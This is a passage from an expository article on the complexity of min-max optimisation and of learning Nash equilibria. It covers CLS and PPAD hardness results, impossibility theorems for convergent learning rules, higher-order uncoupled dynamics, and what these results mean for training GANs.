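| Minimising one non-convex function | polynomial time | CLS-complete |
| A team of two or more against one player | polynomial time | CLS-complete |
| Two players against two | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

All these hardness proofs for min-max problems use many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) treats the smallest case, where each player picks a single number between 0 and 1. It proves that finding a stationary point to many digits is CLS-hard, and that a deterministic method needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ queries to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, so every two extra digits multiply this minimum by ten. At moderate accuracy the problem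 is easy, since checking a grid of points takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ queries.

### Learning rules that work in every game

The results above would allow a learning rule that converges in every game but takes exponentially long. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, ruled this out for rules that map the players' current probabilities continuously to the next ones, without memory or chance. Their result concerns games in which players randomise over short lists of actions.

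The counterexample is a variant of rock paper scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided closed loop. If every starting point flowed to the loop in an orderly way, the loop would have the same topology as the space of all strategies. It doesn't, because the strategy space can shrink to a point and the loop, which has a hole, cannot. Some starting points must therefore end up elsewhere. A similar result holds in a family of nearby games for approximate equilibria, where a player could still gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

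The exact version depends on an unusual game and a strict definition of convergence. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that *non-degenerate* games, which include almost all games, do have convergent rules. The simplest rule picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it. The paper shows that computing the direction is as hard as finding the equilibrium, because a program can quickly find any equilibrium on a given line. A fast way to compute even one step of this rule would therefore make all PPAD problems easy.

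The *Impossibility Conjecture* is that if some rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, and each of its steps takes polynomial time to compute, then all PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms. The rule may take exponentially many steps, so the conjecture is much stronger than a statement about fast convergence.

They prove a weaker version for rules with an easily computed measure of progress that improves at every step until play reaches an equilibrium. If such a rule existed, finding an equilibrium would be a form of local search, and PPAD would equal CLS, which theorists also consider unlikely. Without the progress measure, a standard kind of proof, which queries a convergent rule at a few points and works out an equilibrium from the answers, seems bound to fail. Biggar and colleagues show that an adversary can answer the queries with tiny steps that anyone could have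 computed, and some convergent rule will still fit all the answers.

Memory gives a partial way out. An *uncoupled* rule uses a player's own payoffs but not the other players' payoff functions. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that some games defeat every uncoupled rule that keeps track only of the player's current strategy. *Higher-order* rules also keep auxiliary variables, such as an estimate of how payoffs are changing. In $xy$, suppose each player reacts to its gradient plus $k$ times the gradient's rate of change:

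$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\Big(y+k\frac{dy}{dt}\Big),\qquad\frac{dy}{dt}=x+k\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

Solving for the two rates shows that the squared distance from the origin shrinks at the rate $2k/(1+k^2)$ for any positive $k$, so the circling stops.

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) proves that for any isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every action positive probability, some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to it locally. No single rule works for every game, because the paper constructs pairs of games such that any rule that learns the fully mixed equilibrium of one cannot learn that of the other. Some equilibria also require rules with auxiliary variables that are unstable on their own, and a player using such a rule may fail to find a best response even when the other players keep their strategies fixed.

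### Worst cases and ordinary games

A hardness theorem implies that every efficient method fails on some games, but not necessarily on the games people care about. The hard games here contain simulated logic circuits, which nobody would build into a market or an image generator. The query bound is also weak at realistic sizes, because the construction gives an exponent $c$ of about $\tfrac1{36}$, and $d^{1/36}$ reaches 10 only when each player has $10^{36}$ variables. Finding equilibria may be much harder than this bound implies, but the theorem does not establish that for networks of any practical size.

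Bernasconi and Castiglioni present their result as a more fundamental reason why GANs and similar systems are hard to train. The theorem is consistent with that difficulty but does not show that GAN training contains hard instances. Letcher more cautiously leaves open whether cycles occur in large practical games, where good equilibria may attract play from most starting points.

Practitioners may also need less accuracy than the theorems assume. Bernasconi and colleagues leave open whether, for any fixed $\epsilon$, some method needs only polynomially many queries in $d$, for example $d^{1/\epsilon}$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ and $d=1{,}000$, that would be $10^{30}$ queries, so even a positive answer might not give a usable method.

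Given these theorems, a global guarantee for zero-sum games requires either stronger assumptions about $f$ than smoothness or a target other than a stationary point of the original game. Fiez and colleagues chose a different target in 2021, using an opponent that runs a fixed algorithm. Other researchers use solution concepts that resemble correlated equilibria, which efficient methods can find.
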